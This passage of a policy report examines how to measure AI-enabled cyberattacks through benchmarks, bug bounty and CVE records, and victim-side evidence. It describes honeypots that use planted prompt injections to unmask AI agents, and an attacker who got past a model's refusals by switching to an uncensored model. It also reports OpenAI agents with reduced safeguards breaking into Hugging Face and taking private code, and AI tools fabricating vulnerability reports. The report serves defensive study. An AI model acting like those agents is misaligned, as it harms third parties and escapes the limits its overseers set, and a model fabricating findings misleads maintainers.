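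Careful readers can still disagree about whether a model is ahead of the trend. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) notes that forecasters in early 2025 expected a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by early 2026. Mythos scored 93%, which the Forum calls only slightly above the projection. But a six-point gain means more near the top of the scale. A model that scores 87% fails 13 tasks in 100, while one that scores 93% fails seven, so the higher score means about twice the odds of success. The Forum was also looking at general programming, while Epoch AI looked mainly at exploits. The Forum's members are the leading AI developers, so they have an interest in how the public sees their models.

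The University of California, Berkeley hosts a more open dashboard, the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory. Song (2025) presented it in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, a talk published in November, as a platform where researchers could monitor AI's cyber capabilities together. Outside researchers can submit benchmarks and results for the team to review. A September 2025 version of the Observatory listed 15 benchmarks covering eight kinds of task, including multiple-choice knowledge tests, CTFs, penetration testing, vulnerability detection and patching. That breadth is useful because the Cyber-ECI includes only one benchmark devoted to defense.

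It is unclear whether the Observatory has been updated since its September 2025 list. That list has none of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead in Epoch AI's index, so a dashboard without later updates would have missed much of the jump. A list of scores can also hide how budgets affect results, an effect that AISI measured. Song reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 28% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a benchmark her group built, with one try at each, and about 67% with 30 tries.

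AISI reports AI cyber capabilities in hours, Epoch AI in months ahead of trend, and CAISI in points. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by US experts, concludes that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating these capabilities or tracking how they change. The review adds that the same model may behave differently from one attempt to the next. A single success therefore shows only that a model can complete a task, and evaluators need repeated attempts to estimate how reliably it does so.

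### RAND's two studies

The tests described so far measure what a model can do by itself, not the uplift it gives a person. To measure uplift, AISI commissioned a randomized trial from the research organization RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. Half of the participants had access to AI models. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

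A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up in which AI agents attempted the same challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reached a very different conclusion:

| | Trial with people | Test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots | Claude Code, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process hung |
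| Models | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Models available in April 2026 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | The agents solved them all |
| Cost of AI use | Not reported | Under $20 for all the challenges |

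In the trial, AI seemed to help novices most. On the easiest attack, it raised their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were most of the other estimates. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

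A statistically insignificant result does not show that AI made no difference. For example, if the trial split 80 novices into two equal groups and about half finished, the groups' completion rates would have to differ by more than roughly 20 percentage points to be significant. Such a trial could easily miss an effect that mattered to victims.

The models in the later study were newer, and they worked as agents. In the trial, a chatbot could suggest a command, but a person had to run it, understand the output and decide what to ask next. Novices probably got stuck at these steps. The trial's results fit this explanation, since AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack and less with the later ones. Claude Code ran the commands and read the output itself, so the user's lack of skill mattered much less.

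Because both things changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The second study also had no novice group. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible because the prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, but only another trial with real novices could measure their uplift.

The two studies also show that timing matters. The trial finished in January, but its results came out at the end of May, by which time newer models had made its main finding a poor guide to the present. Testing agents takes hours, so evaluators can repeat it with every new model, which is a considerable advantage for following a trend. Trials with people remain the more direct way to measure uplift, but they are too slow to repeat for each generation of models.

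### Saturated tests and missing defenders

The most immediate problem with this approach is that the tests are becoming too easy for the models. AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. Once a model solves every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

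Evaluators can build harder tests. Wehner notes that AISI was using a third range, "Doing Life", which no model had solved when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. But to keep the trend line intact, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both the old and new tests, as in the example of models A, B and C.

A more basic problem is that AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The networks also contain a deliberate path to the goal, and the tests begin with the attacker already having access. In the freight company example, an agent in such a test could move through every machine and send out the whole customer database without anyone reacting, whereas at the real company that last large transfer might alert the security team.

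Range scores may therefore exaggerate what a model could do to a well-defended company. But they may also understate what a skilled criminal could do with the same model, because the criminal can step in when it gets stuck, build better software around it and spend more on computing. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out.

AISI plans to add active defenses to its tests. Sperisen and colleagues call for the same, but warn that such tests will be more complex and expensive, and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. The approach would then lose some of its main advantage, because a model that does worse this year than last may just have faced a better defender.

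Benchmarks also cover some parts of an attack much better than others. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing tests against the standard stages of an attack. They judged the tests for delivering malware, installing it and controlling it remotely to be very limited in both number and quality. Exploit writing gets more attention, but a serious attack may not need a sophisticated exploit. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) opens with the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which cost its parent company over $2.8 billion. The attackers got in through a remote access portal that did not require a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication).

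RAND's commentary proposes using AI benchmarks to make software safer. AI developers tend to improve what others score them on, so a benchmark that rewarded models for finding and fixing unprotected portals or excessive user privileges could push developers to give their models useful defensive skills. It would also fill part of the gap in coverage that Guo and colleagues identified.

Public dashboards can also be out of date because contributors decide when to publish their results. AISI reached its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026 but published it only in May, so the government knew about the acceleration months before most defenders did. Its measurements of the open-weight gap in 2025 appeared in July 2026. Wehner points out that governments, developers and evaluators may decide not to publish at all, and the results of a classified government benchmark would normally stay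 secret.

### A reference level for field data

Even a perfect test would not show what attackers are doing. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that risk depends on whether a model has a capability, how often people use it, and how much damage follows. Practical obstacles may keep attackers from using a skill that a model has. This objection is correct, so a rising time horizon is not evidence that attacks are rising.

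Supporters of testing can accept all this and still argue that field data are hard to interpret without a measure of what the models could do. For example, few of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to move between machines inside a network. If models could barely do this at the time, the low share is weak evidence of attackers' intentions. If models did it well, attackers either did not need the help, did not know it was available, or were getting it from a model Anthropic could not observe. Testing the same Claude versions on this task would help distinguish these cases, provided developers named the versions in their reports.

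Investigators can also use tests to decide what to look for, and when. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders can estimate when a newly demonstrated skill will be available to attackers whom no developer monitors. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability, so any such date would be approximate.

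Guo and colleagues have tried a simple version of this pairing. They gave each stage of an attack one of four grades: no demonstrated effect of AI, effects shown only in research, early cases in the real world, and large-scale use. In 2025 they found that most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, while AI-assisted phishing and deepfakes were already widespread. Repeating the exercise each year would show which capabilities had moved from research into real-world use. But they acknowledge that most incident reports describe the final damage and not the steps that led to it, which makes it hard to tell what AI contributed at each stage.

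Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would supply some of the missing field evidence. Until such a database exists, a skill that appears in tests but not in incident reports may be one that attackers aren't using or one that investigators can't recognize in attacks.

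## The case for using bug bounty and vulnerability records

Security researchers who report software flaws and criminals who exploit them do nearly the same work to find flaws. If AI helps researchers find serious flaws in widely used software, it can probably help criminals do so too. Records of the flaws researchers find with AI are therefore evidence of offensive capability, and analysts can collect them without waiting for an attack. This evidence is also more realistic than results from controlled capability tests, because nobody planted the flaws and the software's maker usually judges whether each one is real.

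Wehner points out that many observers became alert to the danger when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in well-defended code. State hackers from North Korea and China are also experimenting with AI to exploit vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-assisted zero-days than Google can trace. Researchers' finds are much easier to trace because researchers want credit or payment.

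### What a bug bounty platform records

HackerOne, one of the largest bug bounty platforms, keeps a file on each report. Outsiders can see only part of it:

| Field | What it holds | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | The account of a person or company | Names and ranks on leaderboards |
| Tool used | Whatever the submitter declares | Only what appears in disclosed reports |
| Status | New, accepted, fixed, duplicate or rejected | Disclosed reports |
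| Severity | Low, medium, high or critical | Disclosed reports; platform-wide shares |
| Payout | The bounty for a valid report | Yearly totals; typical amounts by industry and severity |
| Time to fix | Dates of submission and resolution | Platform-wide averages |

The organization that receives a report largely controls when it becomes public. The open-source project curl, for example, long kept each report private to its security team and the reporter while they worked on it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the team quickly dismisses most reports. For the few valid ones, the team agrees on a severity with the reporter, writes a fix and publishes the flaw, usually with a new release.

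HackerOne's publications provide some evidence about AI, but less than they seem to. *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* cites a count from the company's 2025 annual report of more than 1,100 submissions by autonomous agents, nearly half of them valid. In April 2026, HackerOne announced through Business Wire that total submissions had grown 76% in a year. About 25% were confirmed exploitable, the same rate as before, so the number of real flaws reported must have grown about as fast. The announcement links the surge to frontier models, but these figures do not separate AI finds from human ones.

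HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts between July 2025 and June 2026. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the backlog of valid reports grew by 131%. The report also includes a 222% rise in "valid AI vulnerability reports". These concern flaws in AI products, such as chatbots revealing their hidden instructions, rather than flaws that AI found.

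In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague said that AI is good at finding familiar kinds of bugs but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. She expects bounties for routine bugs to fall as automated tools make them easier to find. Lower bounties could distort the data, because researchers may stop submitting the flaws that AI finds most easily, even though criminals can still use them.

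Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* He said the flaws that AI agents find vary widely in impact but tend to be easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm.

The best published figures on AI use come from a much smaller program. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, began tracking in late November 2025 whether researchers had used AI. In the first full week, 16% of reports involved AI. By April 2026, when Wordfence published *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, the share was about 66%. Researchers report their own AI use, but Wordfence pays them the same either way, so they have little reason to lie.

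Wordfence's report volume had also grown by 453% since October. For every 100 reports in October, it was receiving about 553, roughly 365 with declared AI use and 188 without. The reports without declared AI use alone exceeded October's total, which suggests either that AI was not the only cause of the surge or that some researchers did not declare using it.

Researchers outside HackerOne can't do this calculation for its platform. The company publishes its data in aggregate, and the individual reports that its customers agree to disclose are not a random sample.

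### XBOW's climb up the leaderboard

XBOW, the AI agent that reached first place on HackerOne, is the best-documented AI bug hunter. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 submissions as of June 2025, when the agent led the US ranking. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws, accepted another 303 and not yet decided on 158. Another 208 submissions were duplicates, 209 were "informative" (these often fell outside a program's rules) and 36 were not applicable.

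Companies accepted about 49% of XBOW's submissions with a known outcome, which doesn't fit XBOW's statement that companies confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue. But the 49% figure understates XBOW's capability, because a duplicate usually means that XBOW found a real flaw after somebody else did. Counting duplicates as successes raises the share to about 72%. Readers can't see the difference between these two shares if a platform publishes only "valid" reports.

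The rank is a poor measure. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact, with a score of about 17 that reflected mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. According to XBOW, companies rated two-thirds of its findings over 90 days medium or low, which fits his assessment, but they also rated 54 critical. XBOW's staff also contributed to the result by building a system for choosing promising targets and by reviewing every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules required.

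The agent also cost more to run than it earned in bounties. That would not necessarily deter a criminal, who may make far more from a flaw than a bounty would pay.

XBOW's later history shows how much such a series can depend on one company. HackerOne changed its leaderboards to rank companies separately from individuals. Then, in August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would no longer focus on the ranking. If HackerOne's count of about 1,100 agent submissions covers the same months, XBOW probably made most of them. In that case, the count could have dropped sharply because XBOW changed its business plan, with no change in what AI could do.

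### curl and the false reports

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data, and more than 30 billion devices use it, according to SecurityWeek. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed accounts of the reports it receives. During 2025, many were AI-written fabrications. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented.

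The numbers since then have swung widely, and so have curl's procedures:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | How curl took reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week in September | Share fell from over 15% to under 5% | Paid bounty on HackerOne |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% | Back on HackerOne after ending the bounty on February 1 |
| July 2026 | Almost none | None | Closed for a month's rest |
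| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | 13 awaiting publication | Low and medium severity handled in public from October 26 |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% | Stricter definition of "low" severity |

The Russian-language article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) recounts a January statement by Stenberg that gives the fall to under 5%. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, reports the recovery. Together, the figures imply a large increase in real flaws found. Curl would confirm about nine vulnerabilities a year at 3.5 reports a week with 5% confirmed, and about 55 at seven reports a week with 15% confirmed. Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 in 2026.

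Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite curl's recovery as evidence that AI hallucination is rapidly fading. That is plausible, especially since developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. But curl had also stopped paying for reports, which may have driven away people who submitted junk in the hope of a bounty.

The low rate in 2025 was a poor measure of AI's ability. Stenberg was still complaining about false reports in his newsletter of December 13, 2025, but AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to publish. Good researchers were already using AI to find real flaws, though false reports from careless users obscured their findings.

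By October 2026, false reports had practically disappeared. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. However, AI tools still produced exaggerated claims. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

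Part of the low confirmation rate reflects curl's new, stricter standard. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that overloaded maintainers intend to reject more claims about flaws that wouldn't hurt any real user. The same AI report might have counted as a vulnerability in April and as a bug in November. The July pause shows even more clearly how curl's policies can distort the trend. A chart of curl's reports would show a collapse that month, although Stenberg (2026) observed that other security teams were still receiving large numbers of reports.

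### Project Glasswing's disclosures

The organizations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 got it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers had similar models. The program's results may be the richest record of what a frontier model can find in real software, but most of them remain private.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, writes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May and opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. The ledger had not grown by the time of his July report. He could match 126 of the findings, about one in 180, to published vulnerability records, and attackers had exploited one of those 126.

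Some secrecy is necessary because publishing the details of a flaw early would help attackers. Under an embargo, the finder withholds those details until the maker has fixed the flaw or a deadline passes. But Garrity counted more than 150 findings that had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without an update. A company can also keep technical details under embargo while publishing how many findings it has confirmed, rejected and fixed each month.

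Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about AI-assisted discovery. The small number of published records is weak support for this, since slow fixes and embargoes would also keep the number low. But curl's experience with the OSS Scanner suggests that the 23,019 findings are not a reliable count of vulnerabilities either. Outsiders would need to know how many findings the software makers had accepted to tell whether AI has found few real vulnerabilities or many that are not yet published.

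### CVE, the National Vulnerability Database and CISA's list

Most public counts of vulnerabilities start with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international program that gives each published flaw an identifier. The National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, adds information such as severity scores to CVE records. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

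None of these has a standard field for AI discovery. A CVE record can credit a tool, but the credit is optional and does not distinguish an AI agent from older software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, according to Google's researchers, cloud providers also often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier.

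Analysts therefore have to infer AI's role. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organizations and projects. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI thinks the jump is almost certainly due in part to bugs becoming easier to find, but that greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed.

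Garrity instead combined his own tracking with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which gave him 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He considers this close to the overall rate of 1.4%, but that rate is calculated differently, by dividing all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the number of new CVEs. Google's researchers counted only flaws disclosed in 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 0.23%. Attackers may therefore exploit AI-found flaws more often than other new flaws, although 14 cases is a small sample and the two companies rely on different evidence.

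CISA's list is too incomplete to settle the matter. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list.

### From a found flaw to an attack

Defenders may also find flaws that attackers could not, because a company can let a model read its private source code, whereas an outsider often has only the running product. This difference matters little for curl, whose code is public, or for XBOW, which worked on HackerOne without inside knowledge. It matters more for Epoch AI's count, which includes Microsoft, Apple and other companies that can scan their own code.

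Attackers may not need to find flaws themselves, either. Google's researchers attribute most of the recent growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and think AI may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into working exploits. In one case Markovic describes, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. AI's role in finding the flaw doesn't establish that the attackers also used AI.

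Many flaws never lead to an attack. SecurityWeek notes that there are no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a curl vulnerability, despite the effort put into finding such flaws.

### The missing field

The most useful single addition would be a standard field for AI involvement in discovery. Reporters would fill it in on the platform, and the CVE record would include their answer. Wordfence has shown that researchers will answer the question. A yes-or-no box would soon become useless because AI now contributes to every report curl receives. The field should distinguish a person who used AI to write up a flaw from an agent that found the flaw alone, and should record which model was used and whether the model had the source code.

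That would still leave out rejected reports and flaws under embargo. Platforms and AI developers could cover these by agreeing to give vetted researchers one anonymized row per report, with its dates, severity, AI field and outcome, but no technical details. Researchers could then count duplicates properly, correct for pauses like curl's and see embargoed flaws in the month they were found. A federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities could ask for the same fields.

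CISA could link vulnerabilities to AI-enabled attacks by marking them in its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, as it already does for those known to be used in ransomware campaigns. But someone would first have to establish that the attacker used AI, and vulnerability records contain no evidence of that.

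## The case for observing attacks from the victim's side

An attack has to reach its target whichever model the attacker uses, and the target's systems record at least part of it. In the freight company example, the company's laptops and network equipment recorded the intrusion even though the group had switched to an open-weight model, whose use no AI developer could observe.

Victims' records also cover the outcome of an attack, which AI developers usually cannot see. Because these records include attacks with and without AI, investigators could in principle compare whether the AI-enabled ones were faster, got further or did more damage. Usage logs don't allow this comparison, since everyone in them was using a model.

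It is hard to tell which attacks belong in which group, because a victim's logs record commands, files and connections, and a person or an ordinary script could have produced nearly all of them.

### LAMEHUG and VoidLink

The most direct evidence that an attack used AI is malware that contacts an AI model while it runs, such as LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's CERT-UA documented in 2025. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Russian state-sponsored hackers deployed LAMEHUG against Ukrainian targets. Based on the title of CERT-UA's advisory, those targets were in the security and defense sector. An analyst with a sample of such malware can find the query to the model in the code and doesn't have to guess from style or speed whether AI was used.

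A national CERT is well placed to make such a discovery because it receives evidence from many victims and can warn all of them. But LAMEHUG shows only that attackers have used the technique. Most AI assistance probably comes earlier, when someone plans an attack or writes the code, and the finished program then doesn't need to call a model.

VoidLink, a Linux attack framework with more than 30 add-on modules, shows how completely that earlier work can disappear. Analysts at the security company Check Point first took it for months of work by a coordinated team. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a directory, mistakenly left open on the developer's server, that contained source code, planning documents and helper files generated by TRAE, an AI coding tool. The plans described three teams and more than 30 weeks of work, but a test record from December 4, 2025, about a week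 after the project began, showed working malware with over 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that a single person had probably directed a model that wrote nearly everything, including the plans for the nonexistent teams.

Check Point also gave the recovered specifications to the same coding tool, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This showed that the documents could have led to that code. Few investigators will have such documents.

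Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) concludes that analysts should assume by default that AI helped build a piece of malware, even if they see no sign of it. That may be prudent for a defender, but it would make a count of AI-enabled attacks useless for tracking trends, because the share would be 100% every year.

### Inferring an agent from its behavior

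Without a telltale query or a leaked plan, investigators have to work from what the attacker did. Speed alone doesn't show that an AI was involved, because an ordinary script can be just as fast. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) therefore asks whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack, in an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026.

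The attacker got in through a known flaw, collected cloud credentials and used them to fetch a key to another server. From there it took less than two minutes to copy an internal database. Clark finds four signs of a model at work in that last stage:

- The attacker requested tables typical of one kind of AI application, plus one that this application doesn't have, although nothing on the server identified the database.
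- A planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands, which were arriving in quick succession from six different addresses.
- The commands were in a form that suits a program reading the results, with separators between outputs and limits on their length.
- Values from one command's output, such as a password, turned up in later commands.

The first sign is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before requesting the odd table, and could have taken the name from that list. Something still had to read the list and choose a table within eight seconds. That fits an agent, but it is another instance of the fourth sign, not separate evidence. Clark concedes that a script with enough parsing logic could also reuse values, and that careful programmers sometimes format commands this way.

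The argument therefore depends on the signs appearing together, and for this intrusion it is fairly persuasive. But to use the same signs in a yearly count, investigators would need to know how often they appear together in attacks by people with good scripts, and Clark gives no figure for that.

### Attackers' own files

Investigators learn most when they get hold of the attacker's machine. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, points out that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on users' computers. Anyone who copies those logs may get much of the data the AI provider has.

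Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security discovered the attacks on Mexican government bodies when it found long Claude conversations about the breach while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Gambit had no lead from a victim. Wehner notes that Gambit later recovered the instructions and project files for Claude Code from the attacker's servers, along with the file that set what the agent was permitted to do. According to Check Point's summary of Gambit's findings, a single operator compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using commercial AI to do the exploitation work.

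Such files are strong evidence of what the attacker asked for and what the model did, but weaker evidence of the damage. SC Media reports Gambit's finding that the attacker took nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but also that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The agencies' own logs could settle the dispute, but Gambit did not have them. Both sides also had something to gain from their version, since Gambit published on the day it announced $61 million in funding and agencies are usually reluctant to admit breaches.

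In another case, a victim supplied the attacker's files. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a man who copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the whole working directory and gave it to researchers. The directory contained the prompts, the tools, the models' internal reasoning and any policy violations the sessions had recorded. Journalists can sometimes check this kind of evidence too. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) covers a later Gambit case in which Reuters reviewed the data.

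Talos has come closest to building a collection, with what it calls a significant corpus of prompt logs and related files. These can show an attacker's activity across providers. Talos saw one attacker give up on a restricted model and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. The first model's provider would have seen only that the customer stopped sending requests.

The corpus is still a poor basis for estimating how common anything is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers had exposed the files by accident, so the sample consists of careless people. Axios also reports that they used mostly closed models, but this may partly reflect where the logs came from, because Talos names mainly tools that people use with closed models. Many of the people in the corpus were looking for vulnerabilities, and some of them may have been bounty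 hunters rather than attackers.

### CrowdStrike's 89% and Unit 42's 72 minutes

Security vendors also compile yearly statistics from the incidents they see, and two of these are often cited in arguments about AI. CrowdStrike reported that operations by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% in 2025. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research and incident response arm, reported that in the fastest 25% of attacks, based on more than 750 incidents, attackers stole data within 72 minutes.

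CrowdStrike's figure covers operations by groups that it considers AI-enabled. The Paris Peace Forum restates it as a rise in AI-enabled operations, but a group that uses AI for some of its work may run other operations without it. The total can also grow when CrowdStrike learns that another group has started using AI.

Suppose ten groups have the label and run 100 operations in the first year and 110 in the next. In the second year, CrowdStrike finds that six more groups, which run 79 operations a year, now translate their phishing emails with AI, so it labels them too. The labeled groups' total rises 89%, from 100 operations to 189, while the total for all 16 groups rises less than 6%, from 179 to 189. CrowdStrike's real figure may have a different make-up, but the percentage alone can't rule this one out. In this example, the 89% rise would reflect more groups taking up AI, but it wouldn't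 measure how many more attacks AI had caused.

Unit 42's figure measures the speed of attacks in general, so it doesn't depend on deciding who uses AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the fastest quarter of attacks was four times as fast as a year earlier, which implies a previous figure of nearly five hours. They cite this as proof of what AI's speed does for early adopters. But attackers can also speed up by using better scripts, or by logging in with stolen passwords instead of breaking in. The sample consists of cases that Unit 42 worked on, so a change in its clients could also change the figure. And the fastest quarter may speed up while the typical attack stays the same.

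Neither statistic isolates the effect of AI. To do that, a vendor would have to sort its incidents by the evidence of AI involvement and compare attacks on similar targets in the same year. An incident response firm with hundreds of case files could attempt this, but it would first need a consistent way to sort them.

### Honeypots for AI agents

A victim can study only what the attacker happened to leave behind. The operator of a honeypot can test the attacker during the attack.

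Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built decoys for this purpose. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes servers that appeared vulnerable and accepted connections over SSH, the usual way of controlling a server remotely. Palisade spread them across ten internet addresses in various countries. Two tests separated AI agents from everything else:

- **Hidden instructions.** The server's responses included text that told a language model to do something unusual (a prompt injection). A simple script cannot understand such text, and a person has little reason to obey it. An AI agent may mistake it for part of its orders.
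- **Timing.** A model can read a response and produce the next command faster than a person can read and type.

An attacker that follows the hidden instructions and passes the timing test is probably an AI agent. An attacker that followed the instructions was counted as a "potential" agent. An early count found six potential agents among 813,202 interactions, and after about three months there were eight among 8,130,731 attempts. When the total was about eight, only one had also passed the timing test.

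Eight in eight million is about one in a million, but this is not the share of attackers who use AI, because one automated program can make thousands of attempts while an agent may need only a few. The ratio fell from about one in 136,000 to one in a million between the early and later counts, probably because the decoys had attracted more traffic from ordinary bots. The number of distinct attackers would be a better denominator than the number of attempts.

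By June 2026, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions. This was only about twice the total for the first three months, although well over a year had passed. Either traffic had dropped sharply, or the decoys or the counter had not run continuously. Researchers would need to know which explanation is correct before using these figures to measure a trend.

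The hidden instructions may also work less well over time. Developers train models to ignore this kind of text, so a newer agent might ignore it and be mistaken for a script. A weakly protected server with no obvious owner attracts people who attack everything they can find, but a group like GTG-1002, which picked its targets, would have no reason to attack it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organizations that run honeypots begin collecting data on agent activity, and that governments and philanthropists fund research on better designs. Starting with existing operators makes sense because they already have the traffic. VulnCheck, for example, could add tests for agents to its decoy machines. Recording more cases would also make trends much easier to detect. Palisade recorded eight cases in three months, which is consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from roughly 3 to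 16 per three months, so it could hardly have detected a doubling.

A newer kind of decoy imitates an AI service instead of an ordinary server. Some attackers look for companies' unprotected connections to AI models and use them as free computing power. If the connection is a decoy, the attackers' prompts go to the people running it. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that ran a workflow with five AI sub-agents through a decoy after using up its paid credits. Another attacker accidentally sent an active Codex session through a decoy, which revealed a tool for finding more unprotected connections. These decoys collect the same kind of evidence as an AI provider's usage logs without the provider's help, but only from attackers who steal their access to AI.

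### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. The case is unusually informative because the victim and the AI developer each published an account, five days apart. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the two accounts describe the same intrusion from opposite ends.

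Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came first, on July 16. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had helped it detect the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's.

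The developer's account followed on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. A technical report came later. The table compares what Hugging Face could establish with what OpenAI added:

| Question | Hugging Face on July 16 | Added by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | Yes, an autonomous framework, apparently built on a tool for security research | Confirmation |
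| Which model? | Unknown; either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one | GPT-5.6 Sol and, for most of the activity, an internal research model |
| Who was running it? | Unknown | OpenAI, in an internal test of hacking ability |
| Were safeguards active? | Apparently not | OpenAI had reduced them for the test |
| What was the purpose? | Not stated | To find solutions to the test's tasks |
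| What did the attacker reach? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded, and accounts at other services |

Hugging Face had therefore established whether AI was involved, which matters most for a count, without the developer's help. But it could not tell whether the model was hosted or open-weight, which anyone estimating how much activity usage logs miss also needs to know.

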